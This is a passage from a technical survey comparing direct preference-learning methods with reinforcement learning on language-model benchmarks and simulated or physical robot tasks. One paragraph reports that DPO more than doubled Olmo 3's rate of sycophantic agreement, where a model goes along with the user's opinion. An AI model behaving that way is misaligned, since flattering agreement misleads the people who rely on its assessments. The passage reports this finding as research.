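Their method uses a preference model to predict how often judges would prefer the policy's new answers to those in the dataset, then corrects this estimate with the recorded choices. For example, if the preference model gave the first answer a 60% chance of being chosen and the judge chose it, the error is 0.4. The method weights this error by the ratio of the answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference policy. With enough data, the corrected estimate is right if either the preference model or the reference policy is right. However,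 the method requires training another model and generating new answers, which DPO was designed to avoid.

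## How well do direct methods do on language models?

In the first experiments with DPO, in 2023, it matched or beat PPO. Better-tuned versions of PPO outperformed it in 2024. More recent comparisons suggest that generating new answers during training matters more than the choice between DPO and reinforcement learning. Several developers still use DPO, usually alongside other training stages.

### The 2023 experiments

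Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, using models with up to 6 billion parameters. In the first, they trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews, given the opening words. The preference labels for pairs of reviews came from a sentiment classifier, so the researchers knew the true reward and could plot it against the KL divergence from the reference policy. Across 22 training runs with various methods and settings, DPO earned more reward than PPO at every level of divergence. This was true even when PPO trained on the classifier's own scores, so errors in a learned reward model can't fully explain PPO's lower reward.

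The second task was summarising Reddit posts with the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. GPT-4 compared each summary with one written by a person. DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO won 57%, each at its best sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens. PPO's summaries became much worse at high temperatures, while DPO's were more stable. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO beat the reference summaries 36% of the time and PPO 26%, both at temperature 0. Human judges who compared Reddit summaries from the two models preferred DPO's 58% of the time.

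The dialogue experiment had a weaker baseline. Rafailov and colleagues used a publicly available PPO model, but couldn't find a prompt or temperature that made it beat Pythia-2.8B, a model with no preference training. As a rough substitute for PPO, they generated 128 answers to each prompt and used a reward model to pick the best. DPO did about as well or better with only one answer per prompt. The experiment shows that DPO can improve dialogue, but not how it compares with a well-trained PPO model.

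### What better tuning did for PPO

At the time, ChatGPT and Claude used PPO, while models trained with DPO often led academic benchmarks. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) therefore checked whether researchers were using PPO as well as they could. They also tested iterative DPO, which generates new answers in each round, labels them with a reward model or an automatic checker, and trains on the resulting pairs.

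They used Llama 2 7B for dialogue and safety, and Code Llama 34B for programming:

| Test | Before | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, reward-model score | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| SafeRLHF, safe answers | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| SafeRLHF, relative helpfulness | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | 1.69 |
| APPS, introductory problems | 38.6% | Not tested | 34.2% | 44.4% |
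| CodeContests | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

The dialogue score comes from a reward model that none of the methods trained on. APPS and CodeContests are sets of programming problems, and their rows show the percentage solved within several attempts. PPO scored highest in every row except safety, where iterative DPO was 0.4 percentage points ahead but much less helpful. In direct comparisons of dialogue answers, GPT-4 rated PPO's better 42% of the time and DPO's better 30% of the time, and rated the rest as ties.

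Much of PPO's lead on programming came from three changes to the standard setup. With that setup and a batch size of 64, PPO solved 18.0% of the introductory APPS problems, less than half as many as the model it started from. Normalising the advantages in each batch raised this to 38.1%, larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and slowly updating the reference policy towards the trained one raised it to 44.4%. Without these changes, PPO would have scored below iterative DPO. The same changes barely affected dialogue, where standard PPO scored 0.706 and was already ahead.

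DPO was also sensitive to its data. When Xu and colleagues started from a model that had not been trained on answers like those in the safety dataset, only 55.4% of DPO's answers were safe. Fine-tuning the model on safe answers from the dataset before DPO raised this to 71.8%. Removing pairs in which both answers were unsafe raised it to 80.8%, and removing pairs in which both were safe raised it to 95.8%. But the last step also removed the comparisons that trained the model to be helpful, and its helpfulness score fell from 2.46 to −2.86. PPO reached 99.5% safe answers without any of these steps.

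The programming results provide little evidence about learned reward models, because PPO trained on an almost perfect reward from automated tests of whether each program was correct. Iterative DPO used the same tests to label its pairs and still did worse than the model it started from. Ordinary DPO trained on correct and incorrect programs already in the CodeContests dataset, and after one pass through the data it wrote meaningless code. This failure is an extreme case of a policy moving away from the answers that its comparisons cover.

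### Holding the data and starting model fixed

A more closely matched comparison came from Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They started from Tülu 2 13B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, and trained it with both methods on the same five datasets, using at most 60,908 comparisons from each. For PPO, they trained a reward model of the same size on the same comparisons. The table gives average scores on 11 benchmarks, where the starting model scored 56.8:

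| Dataset | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO scored higher on every dataset, by 0.7 points on average. Changing the data had a much larger effect. With either method, the model trained on UltraFeedback scored 6.3 points higher than the one trained on Chatbot Arena. UltraFeedback rates each answer separately on several qualities and averages the ratings. The Chatbot Arena data, which came from volunteers' votes, made models much less safe. It was also only a third as large, but size can't explain why training on it left the model worse than before.

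PPO's advantage depended on the task. PPO scored 2.9 points higher than DPO on coding, 2.3 on safety and 1.3 on reasoning, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness. Ivison and colleagues noticed that the PPO models were far more likely to work through mathematics problems step by step, which may explain the gain in reasoning. The 2023 experiments did not test mathematics or programming, so they missed the tasks where PPO helped most.

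PPO also improved with a larger reward model. Replacing the 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised the UltraFeedback average from 62.2 to 62.8. Most of the gain came from GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, where accuracy rose from 53% to 58%. The result was similar with the newer Llama 3 8B. DPO averaged 64.1, PPO with an 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 64.9, and PPO with the 70-billion-parameter one averaged 65.8.

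### Fixed answers and fresh answers

Since 2024, researchers have increasingly compared DPO with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) rather than with PPO. GRPO generates several answers to each prompt and scores each by how far its reward is above or below the group's average, so it doesn't need a separate value network. Like PPO, it usually trains on answers from the current model, so when it is compared with ordinary DPO, the two methods differ in both the loss and the data.

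*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) varied how often the model generates new answers during DPO training. Every run started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For mathematics problems, a program checked the final answers, and each training pair contained one correct and one incorrect solution. For chat prompts, a reward model scored several answers, and the best and worst became a pair. Offline DPO used the same kinds of labels, but the starting model generated all the answers before training began.

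| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, updating the generator every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| DPO, updating it every step | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Math500 measures accuracy on mathematics problems, and AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure chat quality. On Math500, offline DPO achieved just over half the improvement of online DPO. The online methods' mathematics scores were too close to rank them, and none led on both chat benchmarks. Updating the generator only every 100 steps still gave nearly all the benefit on mathematics, with a Math500 score of 58.9, but the same interval made training unstable on chat.

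This agrees with earlier results summarised in *Humanline* (2025). PPO performs about as well as offline DPO when it trains only on fixed data, and DPO closes much, but not all, of the gap with ordinary PPO when it trains on new answers. Most of the difference thus seems to come from the data. But on chat, online DPO needs an explicit reward model to label the new answers.

Offline DPO's disadvantage may also depend on model size. *Aletheia* (2026) trained models to judge computer programs and measured how well they picked the best of several candidates. GRPO beat offline DPO by 23.3 points at 1.5 billion parameters, but by only 6.7 points at 14 billion.

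*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared training methods across about 240 runs, using Qwen 2.5 models and keeping the prompts and training code the same. The preference pairs came from the models' own attempts at GSM8K problems. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 31.2% on GSM8K before training, 49.1% with DPO, 54.4% after fine-tuning on reference solutions and 58.0% with a version of GRPO. On MATH, a harder benchmark that the models hadn't trained on, scores for all the methods tested were within 0.6 points of one another.

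The 7-billion-parameter model scored 83.9% on GSM8K with DPO and 76.4% with fine-tuning, reversing the order of the two methods. Li didn't run GRPO at this size, so we don't know whether it would still have beaten DPO. Some of the differences in scores also reflect how models format their answers. Before training, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 10.7% under strict rules for extracting the answer and 62.9% under more flexible ones.

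Li also compared DPO with 19 variants of its loss at 1.5 billion parameters, training each five times. No variant was significantly better than DPO after correcting for the number of comparisons. But the best one, ORPO, scored 4.1 points higher than DPO, so this is only weak evidence that none is better. SimPO, which drops the reference policy, was significantly worse than DPO, by 11.5 points, yet it had the highest score of all at 7 billion parameters. This suggests that a gain reported for a new loss at one model size may not carry over to another.

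### What the scores can show

An automated judge's scores depend on its prompt. In the 2023 summarisation study, GPT-4 judged some of the same comparisons as people did. When asked which summary better covered the important information, it chose DPO's over PPO's 47% of the time, which put PPO ahead. When also asked to consider conciseness, it chose DPO's 54% of the time. People chose DPO's 58% of the time. Rafailov and colleagues used the second prompt for their main results because, with the first, GPT-4 favoured longer, more repetitive summaries than people did.

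People agreed with each other on only 65% of those comparisons, about as often as they agreed with GPT-4. Agreement between people was 87% when one of the summaries came from PPO at a high temperature, because that summary was usually much worse. Automated judgments are therefore stronger evidence for large differences, such as the one between offline and online DPO on AlpacaEval, than for small ones, such as 61% to 57%.

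Length bias is a particular risk when a reward model labels the training data and another model judges the results, because both may favour longer answers. In Lanchantin and colleagues' chat experiments, answers grew longer as online training continued, which they attribute to the reward model's bias. They adjusted for length when choosing which version of each model to test, and the AlpacaEval scores are also corrected for length. These steps reduce the problem, but the scores could still reflect other biases that the reward model and the judge share.

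A chat score can also fail to reflect losses on other tasks. After online DPO on chat prompts alone, the same model's Math500 accuracy fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on chat and mathematics together instead raised it to 57.3%, with a slightly higher chat score than after training on chat alone. Lanchantin and colleagues used only one starting model, so it isn't clear how general these effects are.

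Methods trained on "the same data" usually share the same labelled comparisons, but they can still differ in what else they use. In Ivison and colleagues' experiments, PPO also trained on answers it generated itself, and its best result depended on a reward model five times the size of the policy. In Li's experiments, fine-tuning used reference solutions, and GRPO had no KL penalty while DPO had its usual reference policy. Experiments like these can help an engineer choose a recipe, but they are less useful for finding out which part of it caused an improvement.

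How efficient each method looks depends on what researchers count. At 1.5 billion parameters, training with Li's version of GRPO took about six times as long as fine-tuning. But offline DPO needs someone to produce its dataset. When *Aletheia* included this work, a version of GRPO that generated answers in large batches used fewer resources than offline DPO for smaller models. If a suitable public dataset already exists, DPO avoids most of that work.

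### Where developers use DPO now

Training reports published in 2025 and 2026 show DPO being used alongside reinforcement learning. They mostly describe models whose developers are open about their methods, so they may not reflect how the largest commercial systems are trained.

Some developers use DPO to prepare a model for reinforcement learning. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether an answer is correct. Further fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone lowered the model's score on every test, while DPO on the same answers paired with rejected ones improved its performance, so the rejected answers must have supplied useful information. Reinforcement learning gave better overall results after DPO than straight after fine-tuning, although the results were close on some difficult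 mathematics problems.

According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), 125,000 of Olmo 3's pairs didn't need a judge. Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred answers, and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected ones. The larger model's answer was assumed to be better. A GPT model judged another 125,000 pairs.

DPO more than doubled the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3's rate of sycophantic agreement, in which a model goes along with the user's opinion instead of assessing it. The rate stayed high after reinforcement learning. Training only on the pairs labelled by model size produced more sycophancy than training only on the GPT-judged pairs. A benchmark average might not show such an increase.

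*Limite 1B* (2026) describes a small model that also went through DPO early in its training. The model was first trained to match a larger one, then went through offline DPO on about 18,000 pairs before further fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The DPO loss averaged each implicit reward over the tokens in the answer, so that a longer answer wouldn't have a larger reward simply because it had more tokens. The averaging explains the unusually high β of 5, which for a 200-token answer is equivalent to a β of 0.025 in the original loss.

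Other developers use DPO after reinforcement learning to improve how the model talks to users. The reasoning versions of Ministral 3, a family of open models, go through a final stage of online DPO with a reward model. According to *Ministral 3* (2026), this stage is meant to match user preferences and polish conversation. The developers remove the model's reasoning before scoring, so the reward model scores only the answer that a user would read.

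*Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar online stage that also uses the reward model's uncertainty. If the reward model gives one answer a 55% chance of being better, the loss puts a weight of 0.55 on that preference and 0.45 on the opposite one. This loss is lowest when the gap in implicit rewards is 0.2, whereas with an ordinary label the loss keeps falling as the gap grows.

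Apertus 1.5, another open model, is trained with supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning, then DPO, and finally a stage that aligns it with a written charter. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning contributed most to reasoning and instruction-following, raising the 70-billion-parameter model's score by 11.4 points on ACPBench, a test of reasoning about plans and actions.

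Reinforcement learning also shortened that model's chat answers from an average of 367 tokens to 253, and offline DPO then lengthened them to 495. The developers cite this effect as a reason for including the offline stage. Longer answers may be more useful after training that made them terse, but automated judges also tend to prefer longer answers, so chat benchmarks alone can't show how much users gained.

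## How well do they do on robot tasks?

CPL usually beat P-IQL on simulated robot tasks in the experiments that introduced it, while training fewer networks. But when another team made new recordings of the same tasks, CPL did worse than P-IQL on almost all of them. A newer direct method did better on those recordings. CPL's results with human comparisons are mixed, and nearly all the evidence comes from simulation.

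### The MetaWorld experiments

Hejna and colleagues used six tasks from MetaWorld, in which a simulated arm picks an object from a bin, presses a button, opens a door, opens a drawer, slides a plate or sweeps a puck into a hole. For each task, they trained a policy partway, aiming for a success rate of about 50%, and recorded 2,500 of its attempts. The actual success rates ranged from 16% for the button to 60% for the drawer. They then cut 64-step clips from the recordings and labelled them with an oracle, a network they had trained until it always succeeded.

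Their dense dataset has 2,500 clips and compares every pair. Their sparse dataset has 20,000 clips but only 10,000 comparisons, so each clip appears once. The table gives success rates averaged over the six tasks. Fine-tuning means imitating all the clips and then only the preferred ones:

| Input and comparisons | Fine-tuning | P-IQL | PPO | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State, dense | 51.3% | 56.2% | 59.9% | 66.6% |
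| State, sparse | 51.4% | 63.1% | 59.6% | 67.9% |
| Images, dense | 53.3% | 61.5% | Not tested | 64.5% |
| Images, sparse | 53.9% | 64.9% | Not tested | 65.4% |

When the input was a numerical description of the scene and comparisons were dense, CPL beat P-IQL on all six tasks by 8 to 13 percentage points. With sparse comparisons, it beat P-IQL on five, though its lead on the plate task was less than one point. PPO did best on the door and plate tasks with sparse comparisons, but it collected new experience during training.

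CPL also outperformed policies that imitated only the top 5% or 10% of attempts by true reward. Those policies averaged less than 49%. CPL must therefore have learned more from the comparisons than which attempts to copy.

CPL and P-IQL performed about equally well with camera images and sparse comparisons. P-IQL gained more from the switch to images, which Hejna and colleagues attribute to training on randomly shifted copies of each image. They think this improves P-IQL's value estimates, and it can't be done with numerical descriptions. CPL still has the advantage of being smaller and faster to train.

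Hejna and colleagues argue that CPL benefits more than P-IQL from having many comparisons per clip. The averages only partly support this, because CPL did about equally well on the dense and sparse datasets. Its lead over P-IQL was larger on the dense dataset because P-IQL did worse there. The two datasets also contain different numbers of clips.

A cleaner test held the number of clips at 5,000 and increased the comparisons per clip from 2 to 16. CPL improved on every task except the plate, while P-IQL changed less and sometimes got worse. On the door task, the reward model's loss rose from almost zero to about 0.16, which Hejna and colleagues interpret as a failure to fit the extra comparisons. They had tuned every method for 10,000 comparisons and kept those settings, so P-IQL might recover with retuning, but having to retune is itself a practical disadvantage.

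All these scores are averages over eight saved versions of each policy, taken from the best stretch of training. An engineer with only recordings would have to run the policies on a robot to find that stretch, so performance in practice would probably be lower. The same rule applied to every method, so it doesn't by itself explain CPL's lead.

### Labels that suit the method

The main weakness of this test is that the oracle judged clips by regret, as CPL assumes people do, while P-IQL was designed for judges who use partial return. Hejna and colleagues argue that regret labels should help P-IQL too, because its reward model then learns roughly the optimal advantage, which is easier to learn from than the original reward.

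The reply shows that P-IQL can use regret labels, but the test still isn't neutral. Labels from an oracle that judges by regret already account for what each movement makes possible later. P-IQL then estimates values again from those labels, which can add errors but little useful information. Labels based on partial return would test whether CPL still works when its assumption is wrong, and labels from people would show how much this matters in practice.

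### Human comparisons of walking robots

Hejna and colleagues also ran a smaller test with human labels. It used the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker, simulated walking robots from D4RL, a benchmark for offline reinforcement learning. The "medium-expert" datasets combine recordings of a mediocre policy and an expert one, and come with 100 human comparisons each. The "medium-replay" datasets contain the experience a policy collected while training to a mediocre level, and come with 500 each.

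This is very little data for CPL, so the researchers followed An and colleagues in using a preference predictor to label many more pairs. This means that CPL still needed a separate model here.

The table gives normalised scores, where 0 is a random policy and 100 is an expert. Preference Transformer is a two-stage method whose reward model uses the same type of network as a language model:

| Dataset | P-IQL | Preference Transformer | CPL |
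|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium-expert | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |
| Walker medium-expert | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walker medium-replay | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |

CPL beat P-IQL on three of the four datasets but did much worse on Walker medium-replay. Hejna and colleagues suggest that the labels for that dataset may not follow the regret model, because they came from one person who applied rules planned in advance. This is plausible, but they didn't collect new labels to test it. Both two-stage methods coped with the same comparisons, so if the explanation is right, CPL is more sensitive than they are to how people judge.

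The quality of the recordings could also explain the pattern. CPL scored about 109 on both datasets that include expert behaviour and much lower on the two that don't. Without expert recordings, a policy benefits more from combining good parts of different recordings, which P-IQL can do and CPL can't.

D4RL may also be a poor test of preference learning. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 finding that policies can earn high returns on D4RL even when they train on incorrect rewards. A good score therefore doesn't prove that a method learned much from the comparisons.

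### New recordings of the same tasks

Cho and colleagues provide the most direct check on the MetaWorld results. They first ran the published CPL code on the original datasets. Most results were close to the published ones, but on the plate task CPL succeeded 45.3% of the time with dense comparisons, compared with the published 61.1%, and 41.1% with sparse ones, compared with the published 56.4%.

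In these new runs, CPL averaged 64.0% over the six tasks with dense comparisons and 61.9% with sparse ones. The dense figure is still well above P-IQL's published average of 56.2%, but the sparse figure is slightly below P-IQL's 63.1%. Cho and colleagues didn't rerun P-IQL on the original data, so we don't know whether its scores would have changed too.

They then made new recordings of the same six tasks. One collection came from policies with a success rate of about 50%, and the other mixed these with policies that succeeded about 20% of the time. They again labelled 64-step clips by estimated regret. The last column of the table is their own direct method, policy-labelled preference learning (PPL), and all figures are averages over the six tasks:

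| Recordings and comparisons | Fine-tuning | P-IQL | CPL | PPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One skill level, dense | 58.4% | 62.7% | 50.9% | 68.2% |
| One skill level, sparse | 55.4% | 68.7% | 51.1% | 71.7% |
| Mixed skill levels, dense | 42.7% | 52.3% | 34.1% | 57.5% |
| Mixed skill levels, sparse | 44.0% | 57.8% | 40.4% | 66.2% |

CPL scored lower than P-IQL in 23 of the 24 combinations of task and dataset. It also scored lower than fine-tuning in 21 of them, so learning from the rejected clips was usually worse than imitating the preferred ones. On the bin-picking task with mixed recordings and dense comparisons, CPL succeeded 1.2% of the time.

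The reversal is surprising because the tasks and labelling rule were the same, but the data preparation differed. The original code removed everything after the arm completed its task. Cho and colleagues kept it, so some of their clips may show an arm that has already finished, when its movements hardly matter. CPL still changes the probability of every action in such a clip, which could add a lot of noise to its training.

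The labels were probably noisier too. Hejna and colleagues made their oracle's estimates more accurate by training it on the recordings it later labelled, a step that Cho and colleagues skipped. Cho and colleagues also report using a dropout rate of 0.25 when reproducing the original CPL results, but no dropout on the new recordings. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting.

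The results show that CPL's lead depends on how engineers prepare the data, even when the labels come from regret. They don't establish that P-IQL is better in general, because these changes may have hurt CPL more than the other methods, although all of them trained on the same new labels.

PPL's results show that a direct method can work on these recordings. It beat P-IQL in 14 of the 24 combinations, using about 6% as many parameters. On the original data, it did about as well as CPL. PPL takes into account which policy produced each clip, and Cho and colleagues attribute its better results to this.

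Their own follow-up experiment complicates this explanation. If the generating policy is unknown, PPL can assume that it would always have taken exactly the recorded actions. Leaving out the temperature and the weight on rejected clips, the score of a clip is then

$$S(\zeta)=\sum_t\Big[\log\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)+\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\log\pi_\theta(a_{t+l}|s_{t+l})\Big],$$

where L is the number of steps it looks ahead. Each action counts once for itself and again, with a weight of 1/L, for each of the L steps before it. This is CPL's score with most actions counted about twice and the earliest ones counted less.

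This version uses no information about the policy that actually generated the recordings, yet it did only slightly worse than full PPL on recordings from one skill level. Most of the improvement over CPL on those recordings therefore seems to come from changing the weights on the actions. If so, CPL might do much better with different settings. On mixed recordings, removing the policy information reduced performance substantially, so that information seems to matter when the data come from policies of very different quality.

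Cho and colleagues also tested an online version of PPL, which collected new clips and comparisons throughout training. On five MetaWorld tasks it performed about as well as PEBBLE, a two-stage method that explores on its own before it receives any preferences. PPL started from scratch and used about 9% as many parameters. Online learning was quite sensitive to which clips the judge compared, so it still needed careful tuning.

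### When labels are scarce

Direct methods may struggle more when there are only a few hundred comparisons. Gao and colleagues tested inverse preference learning (IPL), which has no reward network but still learns a Q-function, on eight MetaWorld tasks. They compared it with a standard reward model followed by implicit Q-learning, which is essentially P-IQL. The recordings came from the training history of other policies:

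| Method | 100 comparisons | 200 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| IPL | 23.9% | 29.5% |
| Standard reward model | 45.2% | 42.5% |
| Reward model with weighted steps | 62.1% | 68.7% |

IPL did better than these averages in Hejna and Sadigh's original experiments. Gao and colleagues take its weak results as a sign of how hard it is to do without a reward model. But they didn't test CPL, and IPL is quite different from CPL because it uses a Q-function. The results also varied widely between training runs, and the standard reward model did slightly worse when given twice as many comparisons.

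The last row is their own method, which tries to work out which moments in a clip mattered. They found that a standard reward model gives nearly the same reward to every step, because the loss rewards it only for ranking whole clips correctly. Their method uses one expert demonstration to find the important steps. If d_t is the distance from step t to the most similar step in the demonstration, the step's weight is

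$$w_t=\frac{e^{-d_t/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{-d_k/\tau}},$$

where τ controls how strongly the weights favour similar steps. For example, with τ = 0.7, three steps at distances of 0.1, 0.8 and 1.5 have weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The predicted preference then depends on the weighted sum of the rewards, so the reward model learns mainly from steps that resemble expert behaviour.

The method also worked with 200 comparisons from real people. It succeeded 56.4% of the time at closing a box and 70.0% at sweeping an object into a hole, compared with 19.2% and 39.2% for Preference Transformer. The comparison isn't quite even, because only the new method had a demonstration. CPL also has difficulty finding the important moments. Engineers could in principle use the same weights in CPL's sum of log-probabilities and still avoid a reward model.

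### Adding safety labels

A comparison shows which of two clips is better, but both may be unacceptable. For example, a judge might prefer the faster of two clips in which an arm swings dangerously close to a person, and CPL would then make the faster swing more likely. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) addresses this by also labelling each clip safe or unsafe.

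Their method, PRESA, combines these labels with the version of CPL that has a reference policy. It scores a clip by its discounted sum of log-ratios and subtracts the average score of the clips in the dataset. If u is the result, the safety loss before weighting is

$$1-\sigma(u)\ \text{ for a safe clip},\qquad 1-\sigma(-u)\ \text{ for an unsafe clip}.$$

A clip that scores 1 above average has a loss of 0.27 if it is safe and 0.73 if it is unsafe. Training therefore makes safe behaviour more likely than average and unsafe behaviour less likely. PRESA uses this safety loss as a constraint when minimising the preference loss, so matching the comparisons counts only if the policy is safe. PRESA does not need a separate model of reward or danger.

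Gong and colleagues report that PRESA learned safe policies with high rewards from both synthetic and human feedback, and that it outperformed offline methods that had access to the true rewards and safety costs. These results are encouraging for tasks where errors in two learned models could build up over many steps. But we can't infer from them whether plain CPL is better than P-IQL, because PRESA also learns from a label on every clip.

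### Labels from a vision-language model

Another way to reduce human effort is to let an AI model judge the clips. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling* (Luu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used Gemini, a Google model that accepts images as well as text. Gemini received a written description of the task and the first, middle and last frames of each clip. It described and compared the clips in response to one prompt, then gave its final choice in response to a second. Collecting 10,000 comparisons took about 10 hours.

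They trained policies on these labels with the CPL loss, using Hejna and colleagues' recordings of four MetaWorld tasks. The table compares this method, PLARE, with plain imitation, a two-stage method called RL-VLM-F that also uses a vision-language model as the judge, and CPL with labels from the oracle:

| Task | Imitation | RL-VLM-F | PLARE | CPL with oracle labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer open | 61.5% | 67.4% | 84.9% | 87.0% |
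| Sweep into | 49.3% | 65.1% | 65.5% | 84.0% |
| Plate slide | 39.1% | 49.0% | 58.7% | 57.0% |
| Door open | 57.5% | 65.2% | 70.9% | 85.0% |
| Average | 51.9% | 61.7% | 70.0% | 78.3% |

Gemini's labels were not based on calculated regret, so these results suggest that the CPL loss can work without labels designed to match it. PLARE's advantage over the two-stage method may come partly from better labels, because RL-VLM-F was designed to compare single images instead of sequences.

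Gemini's labels were nearly as useful as the oracle's for the drawer and plate tasks but much less useful for sweeping and opening the door, perhaps because three frames don't show enough of what the arm did. Luu and colleagues also found that excluding ties often improved the results, and they adjusted the dropout rate to limit the effect of wrong labels. In their rerun, CPL with oracle labels reached 57.0% on the plate task, close to the original result and well above what Cho and colleagues obtained with the same code. Small differences between results on this benchmark should therefore be treated with some caution.

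Luu and colleagues also tried PLARE on a physical robot, a Sawyer arm with seven joints. The tasks were lifting a banana from a plate and opening a drawer. People controlled the arm with a keyboard to record 100 attempts, about 60% of them successful, and Gemini then made 1,000 comparisons between clips. The policy received the gripper's position and movement and a camera image processed by a pretrained network. It sent commands ten times a second.

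The training was fully offline. Luu and colleagues report that PLARE outperformed their baselines on the physical arm, with a person judging whether each attempt succeeded. The test was small, with one robot and two short tasks. But it required only 100 recordings of mixed quality, a realistic number for a laboratory to collect, and no human comparisons.
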